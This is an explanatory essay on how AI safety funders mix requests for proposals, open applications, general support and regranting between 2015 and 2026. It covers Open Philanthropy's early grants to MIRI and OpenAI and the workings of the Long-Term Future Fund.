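# How AI safety funders mix requests for proposals, open applications and general support, 2015 to 2026

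## The ways of giving a grant, and who funds AI safety

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because they pursue goals that no one gave them. AI companies do some of this research. Universities, nonprofit labs and independent researchers do much of the rest, and they depend heavily on grants from a few philanthropists and, more recently, governments. A funder can issue a request for proposals for research it wants, take open applications on topics the applicants choose, or give an organisation general support and let its staff choose the work. Many funders combine these methods, and the mix has shifted several times since 2015, when Open Philanthropy began to fund the field. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is still the largest funder.

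### One idea, three grants

Open Philanthropy chose the subjects for its early 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research and left applicants to design the projects. Its staff, working with technical advisers, drew up a list of 21 research areas. One was monitoring a model's activations, so a researcher could propose testing whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, can catch an AI agent in the middle of a subtly harmful action. Applicants first sent in 300 words about their idea. The staff aimed to reply within two weeks and, if they liked the idea, to ask for a plan, timeline and budget and decide within roughly two months whether to fund the project.

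She could instead have applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects until it closed in August 2026. Its managers had not asked for work on probes, so she would have chosen the subject as well as the method, and they would have had to judge whether probes matter and whether she was the right person to test them.

The researcher may instead already have a salary at a lab that receives general support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, a second donor, lists its 2026 grant to the research lab FAR.AI as "General support". At a lab with this kind of funding, she proposes the experiment to her research director, who can approve it the same afternoon. The donors have already decided to fund the lab as a whole and may never learn about the experiment.

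### Who picks the topic, and what the money is for

These ways of giving a grant differ in who picks the topic and in what the recipient may spend the money on.

Grants differ in who chooses the topic and in how the money can be spent. In a request for proposals (RFP), or call, the funder publicly names the subjects it wants to fund and invites bids. An open application is a standing invitation for applicants to propose their own projects within a broad remit. A project grant pays for a described piece of work, while general support, or unrestricted funding, goes to an organisation to spend as it judges best.

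A call for proposals can also lead to general support. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered money for computing costs, for single projects of six months to two years, and for general support of existing research organisations outside universities. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, also invited proposals for general support, but set a higher standard for them than for projects because an entire organisation is harder to assess. These applicants needed a record of success, sound finances and future plans close to what they had already done well.

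Applicants to the SFF propose what they like, and nearly every award on its 2026 list is labelled "general support". The label even covers a single event, in the entry "General support of the 9th International Conference for Applied Category Theory". In that case the label can hardly mean much more than that the organisers may spend the money on the conference as they see fit.

Some calls are so broad that they work almost like open applications. Coefficient Giving runs one for "capacity-building", its term for training programmes, events, media and other work that helps people deal with AI risk. The call is open to any such project, from individuals or organisations, and has no closing date. The same team keeps a general application for work that fits neither this call nor a related one, *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk*.

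### When a decision falls, and who makes it

An expression of interest (EOI) is a first-stage application, typically a few hundred words long, which the funder uses to decide whom to invite to submit a full proposal. In the governance call, Coefficient suggested that applicants spend no more than an hour on the EOI, compared with two to six hours on the full form. Funders decide on rolling applications as they arrive, whereas in a grant round they collect applications until a deadline and compare them with each other. A fund can switch between the two. In *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, the managers set a deadline of 15 February because they wanted to recalibrate their funding bar and concentrate their limited evaluation capacity.

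A renewal is a further grant to an existing grantee, usually without an open competition. Coefficient Giving's governance call, for instance, directed former grantees to the staff member who had handled their last grant. In active grantmaking, the funder identifies a gap, designs a project to fill it and recruits someone to lead it. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of Coefficient's AI governance team advertised for a recruiter to headhunt such leaders. Funders can also use public calls to find them. Coefficient's *About Project Tailwind* invited would-be founders to come forward, and the funder also used talent scouts and offered a bounty for referrals.

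Some funders let outsiders choose the grants. In regranting, a funder gives chosen individuals a budget to grant on their own judgement. The platform Manifund counts 22 such regrantors, who have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. The SFF uses the S-process, in which several evaluators, called recommenders, state how much they value each extra dollar, and software combines their answers into one list of grants. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, uses a similar method but calls the recommenders evaluators.

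The SFF also makes speculation grants ahead of an S-process round. These are fast grants, each made by an individual with a budget. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025), about 40 people hold these budgets, which average around $500,000 each. Applicants use one form to apply for both a speculation grant and the next round.

Governments mostly use challenge funds, in which they publish problems and award fixed-term project grants by competition. One example is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. It offers researchers up to £1 million each.

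### What a funder gains and gives up

Reading applications takes staff time, and the time spent per dollar granted depends heavily on grant size. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for the Alignment Project's first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It had £27 million to award, or about £34,000 per application received. Grantmaking.ai, a small initiative housed at Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants in a round that closed in July 2026, or about $1,700 per application. Coefficient dealt with this in its governance call by preferring first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and suggesting that smaller projects look elsewhere first. General support also saves time, since one investigation of an organisation can cover dozens of experiments that the funder then need not read about.

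Each way of giving also requires the funder to know different things in advance. To write a good call, a funder must know which topics matter. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2025 that its 21 areas leaned towards subjects its own evaluators knew, and it did not present them as the most important ones. General support requires knowledge of an organisation and its managers. Active grantmaking requires both kinds of knowledge, and the funder must also know whom to approach. Open applications need the least preparation but are harder to evaluate, because someone has to compare proposals as different as a theory paper and a summer school.

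Funders also never hear about some work. Researchers whose ideas aren't among a call's listed topics may not apply, even if the call allows exceptions. A funder that relies on its own contacts will miss people outside them. In 2024 Open Philanthropy said publicly that it expected to find most grants by searching and networking, would fund very few unsolicited proposals, and had no formal process for accepting them, though some of its programmes ran calls for proposals.

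Regranting is one way funders try to reach more grantees. *Regranting in 2026* gives the example of ChinaTalk, which was a part-time publication with a budget of $35,000 a year when two Manifund regrantors gave it $38,000, its first outside funding. It now has five full-time staff and has since received money from Coefficient and other funders. The case shows that a regrantor can fund a project before a large funder does. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because it is one of the successes chosen for an essay that argues for regranting.

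Speed varies more than the labels suggest. An S-process round takes six to eight months from launch to recommendations, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026). A speculation grant can come a week after the request, though the fund promises no date. In a case of active grantmaking, Coefficient reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. In the fast cases, very few people had to agree. A call for proposals could probably move as quickly if one person could approve grants, except that it would still have to wait for the bids.

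The main argument for general support is that it lets grantees change course. A lab with unrestricted money can drop a line of work as soon as a new model makes it pointless, whereas a lab with a project grant would normally have to go back to the funder. In its governance call, however, Coefficient wanted general-support grantees whose plans resembled their past work, and told organisations about to change direction to apply for a project grant instead.

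### The funders, their sums and their routes

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Under that name it worked mainly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna. When it announced the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it wanted to help many more donors give, and it turned its programme areas into funds that others can pay into. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $100 million in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025.

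The sums below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), except those for the Alignment Project, and many are estimates. Coefficient and the SFF publish how they give grants. For most other funders, the table follows Manifund's account of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How to ask for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funder and donor adviser | $409M | $1B | Two rolling calls, a call for founders and one team's general application; staff find most grants themselves |
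| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | No route for AI safety work |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60M | $200M | Occasional calls, none open |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | Email, but most proposals get no reply |
| Astralis Foundation | UK nonprofit that pools donors' money | No figure | $100M | No unsolicited requests |
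| SFF | Organiser of grant rounds for donors | $35M | $64M | Rolling application for speculation grants and the next round |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform on which donors share evaluators | $0 | $45M | Rolling application, considered in the next round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | About $15M | $40M | No open application |
| Alignment Project | UK-led pool of public, company and charitable money | No awards yet | Over £27M (first round) | Competitive calls |
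| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | Calls only; all three for 2026 have closed |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | About $0 | $11M | Rolling applications |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | No figure | About $10M | Rolling applications |
| Manifund | Public funding platform | $6M | $8M | Public proposal on its site |
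| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M (as predecessor) | $4M | Rolling applications |

Totals depend on what is counted. For 2025, Manifund added up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds and got $409 million, while Coefficient reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $1 billion, but that covers every cause, including malaria and farm animals. Coefficient expects to pass $1 billion for AI safety in 2026 on its own narrower count, so the figure in the table is probably low. The public lists also omit Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new research organisation.

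The table shows more funders than independent sources of money, because some money appears in it twice. Coefficient has made a large grant to BlueDot, which also makes grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund and Schmidt Sciences both pay into the Alignment Project. Moskovitz, who with Tuna is the main donor behind Coefficient, is also the SFF's second donor and contributes to Lightcone Commons. According to the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

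The six funders in Manifund's table that take general applications (the SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund) together expect to give about $142 million in 2026, under 8 per cent of the roughly $1.85 billion expected from all thirteen funders. The share open to uninvited applicants must be somewhat higher, since Coefficient also takes applications through its rolling calls, but Manifund does not separate that money from the grants that Coefficient's staff sought out.

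## 2015 to 2020: General support for a few organisations

The first formal call for AI safety research came before any of the routes funders use now. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit in Boston, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI used about $6 million of this for a request for proposals and published a document on research priorities with it. Nearly 300 applicants responded. According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, FLI chose 37 teams to receive about $7 million. That averages roughly $190,000 a team for up to three years.

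Open Philanthropy contributed the extra $1,186,000 after its staff read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, one of their technical advisers, and concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. The staff thought it was too early to know which research directions would matter, and they hoped a competition would bring in experts from many backgrounds. It did, with winners working on computer science, law, economics and autonomous weapons.

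Open Philanthropy also described problems with the call. Some applicants couldn't tell what was eligible. FLI advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason, and that this helped explain why few funded projects dealt with deep learning, though it never got to ask the teams. If so, the loss was considerable, because deep learning underlies today's leading AI systems.

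Open Philanthropy was pleased with the competition overall, but for the next five years it gave much of its own AI safety money to organisations and people it had picked. It made its first call for alignment research in 2021.

### Why Open Philanthropy backed people over topics

Holden Karnofsky, then executive director of Open Philanthropy, explained its general approach in an April 2016 essay called "Hits-based Giving". He started from expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probability. On this view, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is worth the same as one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000.

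Karnofsky then argued that risky grants will often be the better ones, because a few enormous successes probably account for much of what philanthropy has achieved. One example is the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, commonly credited with starting the Green Revolution. He conceded that such examples may suffer from survivorship bias. But philanthropists don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide public, so he thought they were better placed than governments or investors to back early and strange ideas, including ideas more than 90 per cent likely to fail.

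Karnofsky concluded that a funder should drop any rule that would have screened out the great successes of the past. He therefore would not insist on strong evidence, defer to expert consensus or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. To tell good bets from bad ones, he suggested knowing a field and its people very well, or trusting someone who does. He would let the best-informed person decide, because a compromise among many people rarely produces an unusual choice. For the same reason, he thought funders should support strong leaders with "no strings (or minimal strings) attached" rather than pay unremarkable people to carry out the funder's own plans.

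Only this last part of the argument favours general support. A funder could accept a 90 per cent chance of failure and still write a tightly specified project grant. The case for latitude depends on the grantee knowing better than the funder what to do next, and on the funder being able to recognise such a grantee. The second condition is hard to check in a small field where the funder's staff and the grantees are often friends. Karnofsky knew this, and wrote that he lived with people whose values he shared and that excluding friends as advisers or applicants would mean losing some of the opinions he valued most. He relied instead on disclosure and a deliberate search for counterarguments.

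Ten years later Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, gave a simpler explanation for the early AI grants. He said the field was tiny and short of both talent and strategic clarity, so the funder mostly supported training and young research centres and gave them a lot of freedom to explore. By early 2025, he wrote, researchers had useful paradigms but the field was short of money and people, and his staff issued a detailed call for proposals.

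Uncertainty about research directions explains why there were no narrow calls before then, but it doesn't fully explain why the money went to organisations. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had used the same uncertainty to justify a broad open competition. The preference for chosen leaders also depends on Karnofsky's claim that a funder can identify them.

Berger gives the training programme MATS as an example. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to some students affiliated with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative for a side project, a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. MATS had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff for its first cohort. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 scholars, accepts 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

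The return on $250,000 is striking, but Berger chose this example with hindsight and doesn't say how many similar grants came to nothing. He discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025. The example is also better evidence for funding unproven people early than for giving unrestricted money, because the students had a particular programme in mind.

### What the early grants paid for

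Open Philanthropy gave general support to some of its early grantees and gave others money for a specific purpose. The table lists the grants discussed here, with the sums rounded.

| Recipient | Date | Sum | General support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | August 2016 | $0.5M | Yes |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | August 2016 | $5.6M over five years | No, to launch a university centre |
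| Future of Humanity Institute | March 2017 | $2.0M | Yes |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30M over three years | Yes, with a board seat |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3.75M over three years | Yes |
| AI fellowship, first class | May 2018 | $1.2M over five years | No, support for seven doctoral students |
| MIRI | February 2019 | $2.7M over two years | Yes |
| AI fellowship, second class | May 2019 | $2.3M over five years | No, support for eight doctoral students |
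| MIRI | 2020 | $7.7M over two years | Yes |
| AI fellowship, third class | 2020 | $2.3M over five years | No, support for ten doctoral students |

MIRI is the hardest case for the theory, because Open Philanthropy had serious doubts about its research. MIRI, a nonprofit founded in 2000, was among the first to describe the problem of aligning AI with human values in detail. It had since turned to highly theoretical work on how to design a reliable reasoning system. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked it for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student divided the reviewing, and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. They judged the total output comparable to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that,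 without much longer discussions, the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress.

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead. It had several reasons for still making a grant. Its own assessment might be wrong, since few people were qualified to make one. MIRI had done useful things in the past that nobody could have predicted. MIRI's pessimism about standard approaches added some diversity to a small field, and MIRI's staff had put a lot of time into the review. Most of these are reasons to keep an organisation going whatever it works on next, and general support suits that purpose better than a project grant.

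Fourteen months later the funder made a much larger grant, mainly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed and praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that most advisers' arguments still left the staff sceptical of the research, but that they now saw a real chance it would prove extremely valuable. They also worried less that a big grant would look like a big endorsement, because they had made several others in the field. They aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

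From 2019, Open Philanthropy set grant amounts through its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, made up of its staff and trusted outside advisers. Members read and discussed material from several organisations, and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some of it. The funder then averaged their figures. Staff had found it hard to judge the right size for each grant, and they admitted that they did not understand the grantees well enough to provide proper oversight, given how much of the grantees' funding they supplied. They also said that other donors sometimes overestimated the depth of Open Philanthropy's investigations. Limited oversight is a weakness of general support, and the committee only partly remedied it, because its members relied on material from the organisations themselves.

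The committee's first round gave MIRI $2,112,500 (MIRI, 2019). Open Philanthropy added to this in November 2019 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*). The $7.7 million grant that followed was the largest MIRI had ever received (MIRI, *April 2020 Newsletter*, 2020). The Long-Term Future Fund, which had started in 2017, gave MIRI $100,000 at about the same time. Open Philanthropy disbanded the committee in February 2022.

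When Open Philanthropy funded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, it listed topics that the centre "may focus on" but left the choice to its leader, Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook. Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, but he did not plan to open a centre without much more. Open Philanthropy thought that a well-funded centre at a major university would draw researchers into AI safety and make the subject respectable. Its early research into how new fields grow also suggested that successful philanthropists often fund such centres. It estimated a 50 per cent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of its advisers. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records that Open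 Philanthropy renewed the grant in January 2021 for five years at $11,955,246.

The AI fellowship was an open competition between individual researchers. Open Philanthropy chose the first seven doctoral students from more than 180 applicants for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and interest in the long-term effects of AI. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* describes a "broad mandate" for the fellows to work out which research would be most valuable. Open Philanthropy also wanted the fellows to form a community, and planned gatherings once or twice a year. In 2020 it chose ten fellows from more than 380 applicants. The fellowship shows that a funder can give researchers freedom without relying on its own contacts.

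### The $30 million for OpenAI

In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit about a year old. It had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, which would have been a project grant. Open Philanthropy (2017) instead proposed $10 million a year for three years in general support, and a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, who would oversee its safety and governance work with another board member.

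The grant to OpenAI was more than three times the first grants to MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Future of Humanity Institute combined. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. It reasoned that if AI became transformative within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk, so a close relationship with it would be worth more than any particular line of research. Because OpenAI had other sources of income, the grant would also not make it too dependent on one donor.

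Karnofsky's essay had recommended unrestricted money as a way of leaving decisions to the grantee, but with this grant Open Philanthropy was paying for a say in them. The funder and grantee also had close personal ties. Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this on the grant page.

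Hoffman, an early critic, complained in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that Open Philanthropy had made its largest grant ever to buy a seat on OpenAI's board. He suspected that OpenAI was not working on problems relevant to superintelligence, and feared that it would draw attention and money away from groups that were, such as MIRI. OpenAI has since become a leading AI developer, and the more serious objection now is that the grant may have helped speed up the technology whose risks Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce.

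The reply to this depends on what OpenAI would have done without the money. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant, who had reviewed communications from the time and talked to Karnofsky, thought that OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit company somewhat sooner than 2019. Other early donors might also have given more. Another participant found this reasonable but asked whether OpenAI would have achieved enough to attract Microsoft's $1 billion before its money ran out.

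Neither side can settle that question, and the reply addresses only the possible harm, not whether the seat did any good. Open Philanthropy's own test was whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" or changed Open Philanthropy's thinking. That test is harder to apply to general support because there is no specific project to inspect at the end. A grant for safety research would have left a list of papers, though it might also have freed OpenAI's other money for building more capable systems.

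### Evidence from other fields

The best-known study of funding people, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), compared US biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similar scientists who depended on the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute appoints researchers for about five years, usually renews them at least once, reviews them leniently the first time, and lets them change direction freely. A standard NIH grant pays for a specified project over three to five years, and a scientist whose project fails may not get another grant.

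The economists compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, giving more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators in publications, NIH funding and other characteristics before appointment. They estimated that the programme raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent, and of papers in the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The investigators also moved to newer topics and published 35 per cent more papers that ranked below their own least-cited earlier paper. These results roughly fit Karnofsky's theory, which predicts both more hits and more misses.

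The comparison wasn't a randomised experiment, however, and the institute may have picked scientists who were about to do well for reasons that don't show up in their records. Besides freedom, the investigators had generous budgets, prestige and detailed feedback from eminent reviewers, and the authors could only partly separate these effects. Nintil, a blog on science funding, says the size of the effect may be too good to be true and doubts that the model would work beyond a narrow elite. That doubt matters for AI safety because the early grantees included students with a side project, whereas the institute's researchers already had their own laboratories and strong publication records.

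Project grants can also restrict researchers less than they seem to. In 1980, NIH reviewers told the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop the riskiest of his three proposed projects, which was on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He accepted the grant and put almost all his effort into that project, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

For organisations, the closest evidence concerns the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, who has given large sums to more than 2,000 nonprofits with few reporting requirements and no spending deadline. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) concludes a three-year study of these gifts for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which surveyed recipients and used tax filings to compare them with similar organisations that Scott had not funded. According to the Center, the recipients had stronger finances, documented results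 from their programmes and less burnout among their leaders. Many foundation leaders had feared that recipients would waste the money or face a large funding gap once it ran out. Neither problem had appeared on any significant scale, though the researchers cautioned, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), that the full effects could take decades to understand.

This is encouraging about waste, but it is weaker evidence on whether unrestricted money works better than restricted money. Scott's gifts were unusually large, and an organisation's finances would improve after a large restricted grant too. Tax filings show income and spending, so the evidence on results comes largely from the recipients, who have reason to be grateful. The center has also received money from Scott, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *With Latest $7 Billion in Gifts, MacKenzie Scott Takes a Stand*.

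A later Fortune article (2025) suggests that the gifts may have gone well partly because Scott's team researches organisations extensively before giving. If so, the success of such gifts depends heavily on how well an outsider can judge the recipient, and an established charity is probably easier to judge than a research group with an unusual theory. Open Philanthropy investigated MIRI more thoroughly than most funders investigate any grantee, and still could not tell whether its research was valuable.

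## 2017 to 2025: Open applications to the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small grants, such as $5,000 for a student to learn about AI safety. A funder can't spend as long on a grant of that size as Open Philanthropy could on MIRI, where grants in the millions of dollars justified 100 hours of a programme officer's time. The fund was part of EA Funds, a set of funds that pool public donations for causes favoured by effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. From 2017 until it closed in 2026, the fund made over 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, or about $42,000 a grant.

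### Grants too small for other funders

When the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) took public questions, someone asked why all but one of its latest grants had gone to individuals. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, answered that Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000. Many private donors also avoided individuals and new groups without charitable status, because such gifts weren't tax-deductible. The fund's host charity could accept a deductible donation and pass the money on.

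The managers also thought they were better at judging people than at judging organisations. Habryka doubted that they could properly check a group that spent $1 million a year, and three grants of $500,000 would have used up almost all of the fund's annual budget. He wanted the fund to support projects early and larger funders to take over the ones that worked. Adam Gleave, another manager, estimated that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30 per cent a year and still train new staff well, so talented people needed another source of income until there was room for them.

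Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from 2021 to 2023, was particularly keen to pay people to find out whether they suited AI safety. If a physicist given a few months' stipend turned out to be good at it, the stipend might lead to a whole career of research. Karnofsky had made the same argument for risky grants. The managers disagreed about what to fund after that first stipend. Gleave thought that people rarely did great work alone and wanted to know why no organisation would suit the applicant. Some colleagues distrusted the incentives in universities and were happier to fund independent researchers for longer.

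The grants listed by the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) varied widely in size. One person received $1,200 for 40 hours' work to finish a paper on governing AI through computing power. Six-month research stipends were mostly between $10,000 and $70,000, and a new organisation for studying the inner workings of AI models received $195,000. One of the largest grants, $316,000, went to the training programme MATS in 2022.

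In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, or about 16 per cent. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263, or 30 per cent, according to Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. These figures include many applications that had no chance, such as requests on behalf of local recycling charities. Excluding those that managers rejected at a glance, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put the acceptance rate from January 2022 to April 2023 at 50 per cent, up from the managers' 2020 estimate of 15 to 30 per cent on roughly the same basis. The rate probably rose because large funders had begun to give the fund money, which let it pay for everything it thought good enough.

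### What happened to an application

Suppose a researcher applied in 2022 for six months' pay to test probes. The managers had at first suggested spending 30 to 60 minutes on the form if the project was already well developed, and then raised this to between one and four hours. The chair assigned the application to one manager, who typically worked for the fund three to ten hours a week alongside another job. That manager read the proposal, could consult references and looked for evidence that the researcher was able to do the work. If she came from another field, Bergal would ask whether her earlier research was impressive by that field's standards and give a lot of weight to talking with her.

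In 2020 the managers scored applications from −5 to +5, with zero meaning no impact, and funded those that averaged at least 2.5. The sister AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes nearly the same method. There, one manager writes an assessment before the others score.

Averaging lets an enthusiastic minority get a proposal funded. If one of five managers gives a proposal 5 and the other four give it 2, the average is 2.6 and the proposal is funded, even though four managers scored it below the threshold. If one of those four dislikes the idea and gives it −1 instead, the average drops to 2 and the proposal fails.

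This protection for unusual ideas weakened as the fund grew. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), the fund's managers gave somewhat different answers about how many people assessed each application. One said that a single manager evaluated the vast majority and the chair then checked the decision. Another said that two or three people usually assessed each one, with more for large or borderline grants. Bergal's account agrees with the first. With only one evaluator, a proposal was much less likely to reach another team member who would have been enthusiastic about it.

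The manager also set the amount, which the chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed. For new applicants, the fund's rule of thumb was 70 per cent of what the person would earn for similar work in industry in the same place. By this rule, someone who would earn $100,000 a year in industry would get $35,000 for six months. Managers were more likely to cut a request well above this level than to raise one well below it. The fund aimed to pay enough that researchers didn't have to make huge sacrifices, but not so much that it attracted people who mainly wanted easy money.

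The host charity checked that each grant was legal before paying it, which was hardest for the most open-ended requests. In late 2021 the managers passed two such requests to a private donor (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*): $50,000 for general research by John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher they admired, and $60,000 for Peter Hartree to pursue independent study and a few special projects. Wentworth's work might have strayed outside what a charity can fund, and the public benefit of independent study is sometimes hard to prove. Charity law could therefore push the managers towards described projects even when they were willing to trust a researcher to choose what to do. They planned to make grants like Wentworth's themselves in future.

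A researcher who wanted to continue had to apply again. The managers examined the earlier work in detail and generally applied a higher standard, since they had expected many first grants to fail. Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, met it several times. Habryka disagreed quite strongly with most of the research directions Turner had chosen, but approved $220,000 for another year in 2023 because Turner kept getting more insight out of them than Habryka had expected. If Habryka had written a call for proposals on the topics he found most promising, it would probably not have covered Turner's work.

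### Managers with other jobs

EA Funds chose to rely on part-time managers. It argued that people who spend most of their week working on a problem are better judges of which projects matter, and that this is especially valuable because grantmakers rarely find out whether their grants did any good (EA Funds, 2023). Habryka, for example, ran the online forum LessWrong, and two guest managers in 2023 were working on technical AI safety. When the Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in 2026, its head accepted that full-time staff are better at processing large numbers of small grants, but still thought that full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop a deep understanding of the field.

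The policy made hiring difficult because the excellent researchers the fund most wanted as managers also had the best reasons to turn the job down. Bergal found technical AI safety the hardest area to recruit for, and said she was a poor advocate for the job because she wasn't sure good researchers should take on the extra work. Several managers left to concentrate on their main jobs.

A former manager who commented on Bergal's post wanted the fund to hire people with more time and less expertise. The former manager thought managers had a fair amount of power but little training and support, and had become sceptical of a system that mostly moved money within existing social circles with relatively little supervision. An open form lets strangers apply, but money can still stay within those circles if managers rely on references from people they know.

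It is hard to say whether the part-time experts chose better grants than full-time staff would have. Zhang guessed that the fund's marginal grants, the last ones it could afford, were at least as good as those of the other large funders in its area, but he offered this as a low-rigour estimate, and he was one of the fund's managers. In 2023 EA Funds was working with outside investigators to evaluate past grants.

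### Rounds, rolling decisions and rounds again

The Long-Term Future Fund began with grant rounds. In early 2019 it kept its application form open for about a month, then reopened it for two weeks after receiving an unexpected donation of about $715,000 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). In 2019 and 2020 it held three rounds a year, each with about 50 applications and $450,000 in grants. Someone who had just missed a deadline could therefore wait about four months for the next one, and then longer for a decision.

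Bergal became chair in February 2021 and pushed for rolling applications, which she considered the biggest change of her time there. She thought the change had greatly increased the fund's impact, because people brought the fund projects that other funders' deadlines or narrower remits excluded. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Some of that growth would surely have happened anyway as more people became interested in AI safety, so the increase doesn't show how much the rolling system added.

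Rolling decisions were harder on the managers, who could no longer plan for one busy stretch per round. They had to track a separate deadline for each applicant and work steady hours all year, on top of another job and without a boss to hold them to it. Bergal concluded that the change had made an already fragile arrangement worse.

Many applicants got quick answers, and the median reply between January 2022 and April 2023 took 29 days. The average over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a small number of people waited a very long time. Applicants could not know in advance whether they would be among them. One wrote in 2023 that they had applied at the end of April and emailed twice over four months without an answer, and a manager apologised.

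The fund also raised its funding bar, the standard a proposal must meet, at the end of 2022, while applications were coming in. Bergal and her colleagues calculated that 28 per cent of their earlier grants that year would not have met the new bar. An equally good researcher could therefore have been funded in June and rejected in December. The bar can also change between funding rounds, but each round at least compares everyone who applied at the same time.

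The Long-Term Future Fund went back to grant rounds for early 2025 as a trial. It wanted to recalibrate its funding bar while the supply of money and good projects was changing quickly, give donors clearer feedback on what their contributions achieved, and let applicants know when they would hear back. The first reason is the strongest, because a manager who sees all the proposals together can rank them and fund the best until the money runs out, instead of guessing whether something better will arrive next month.

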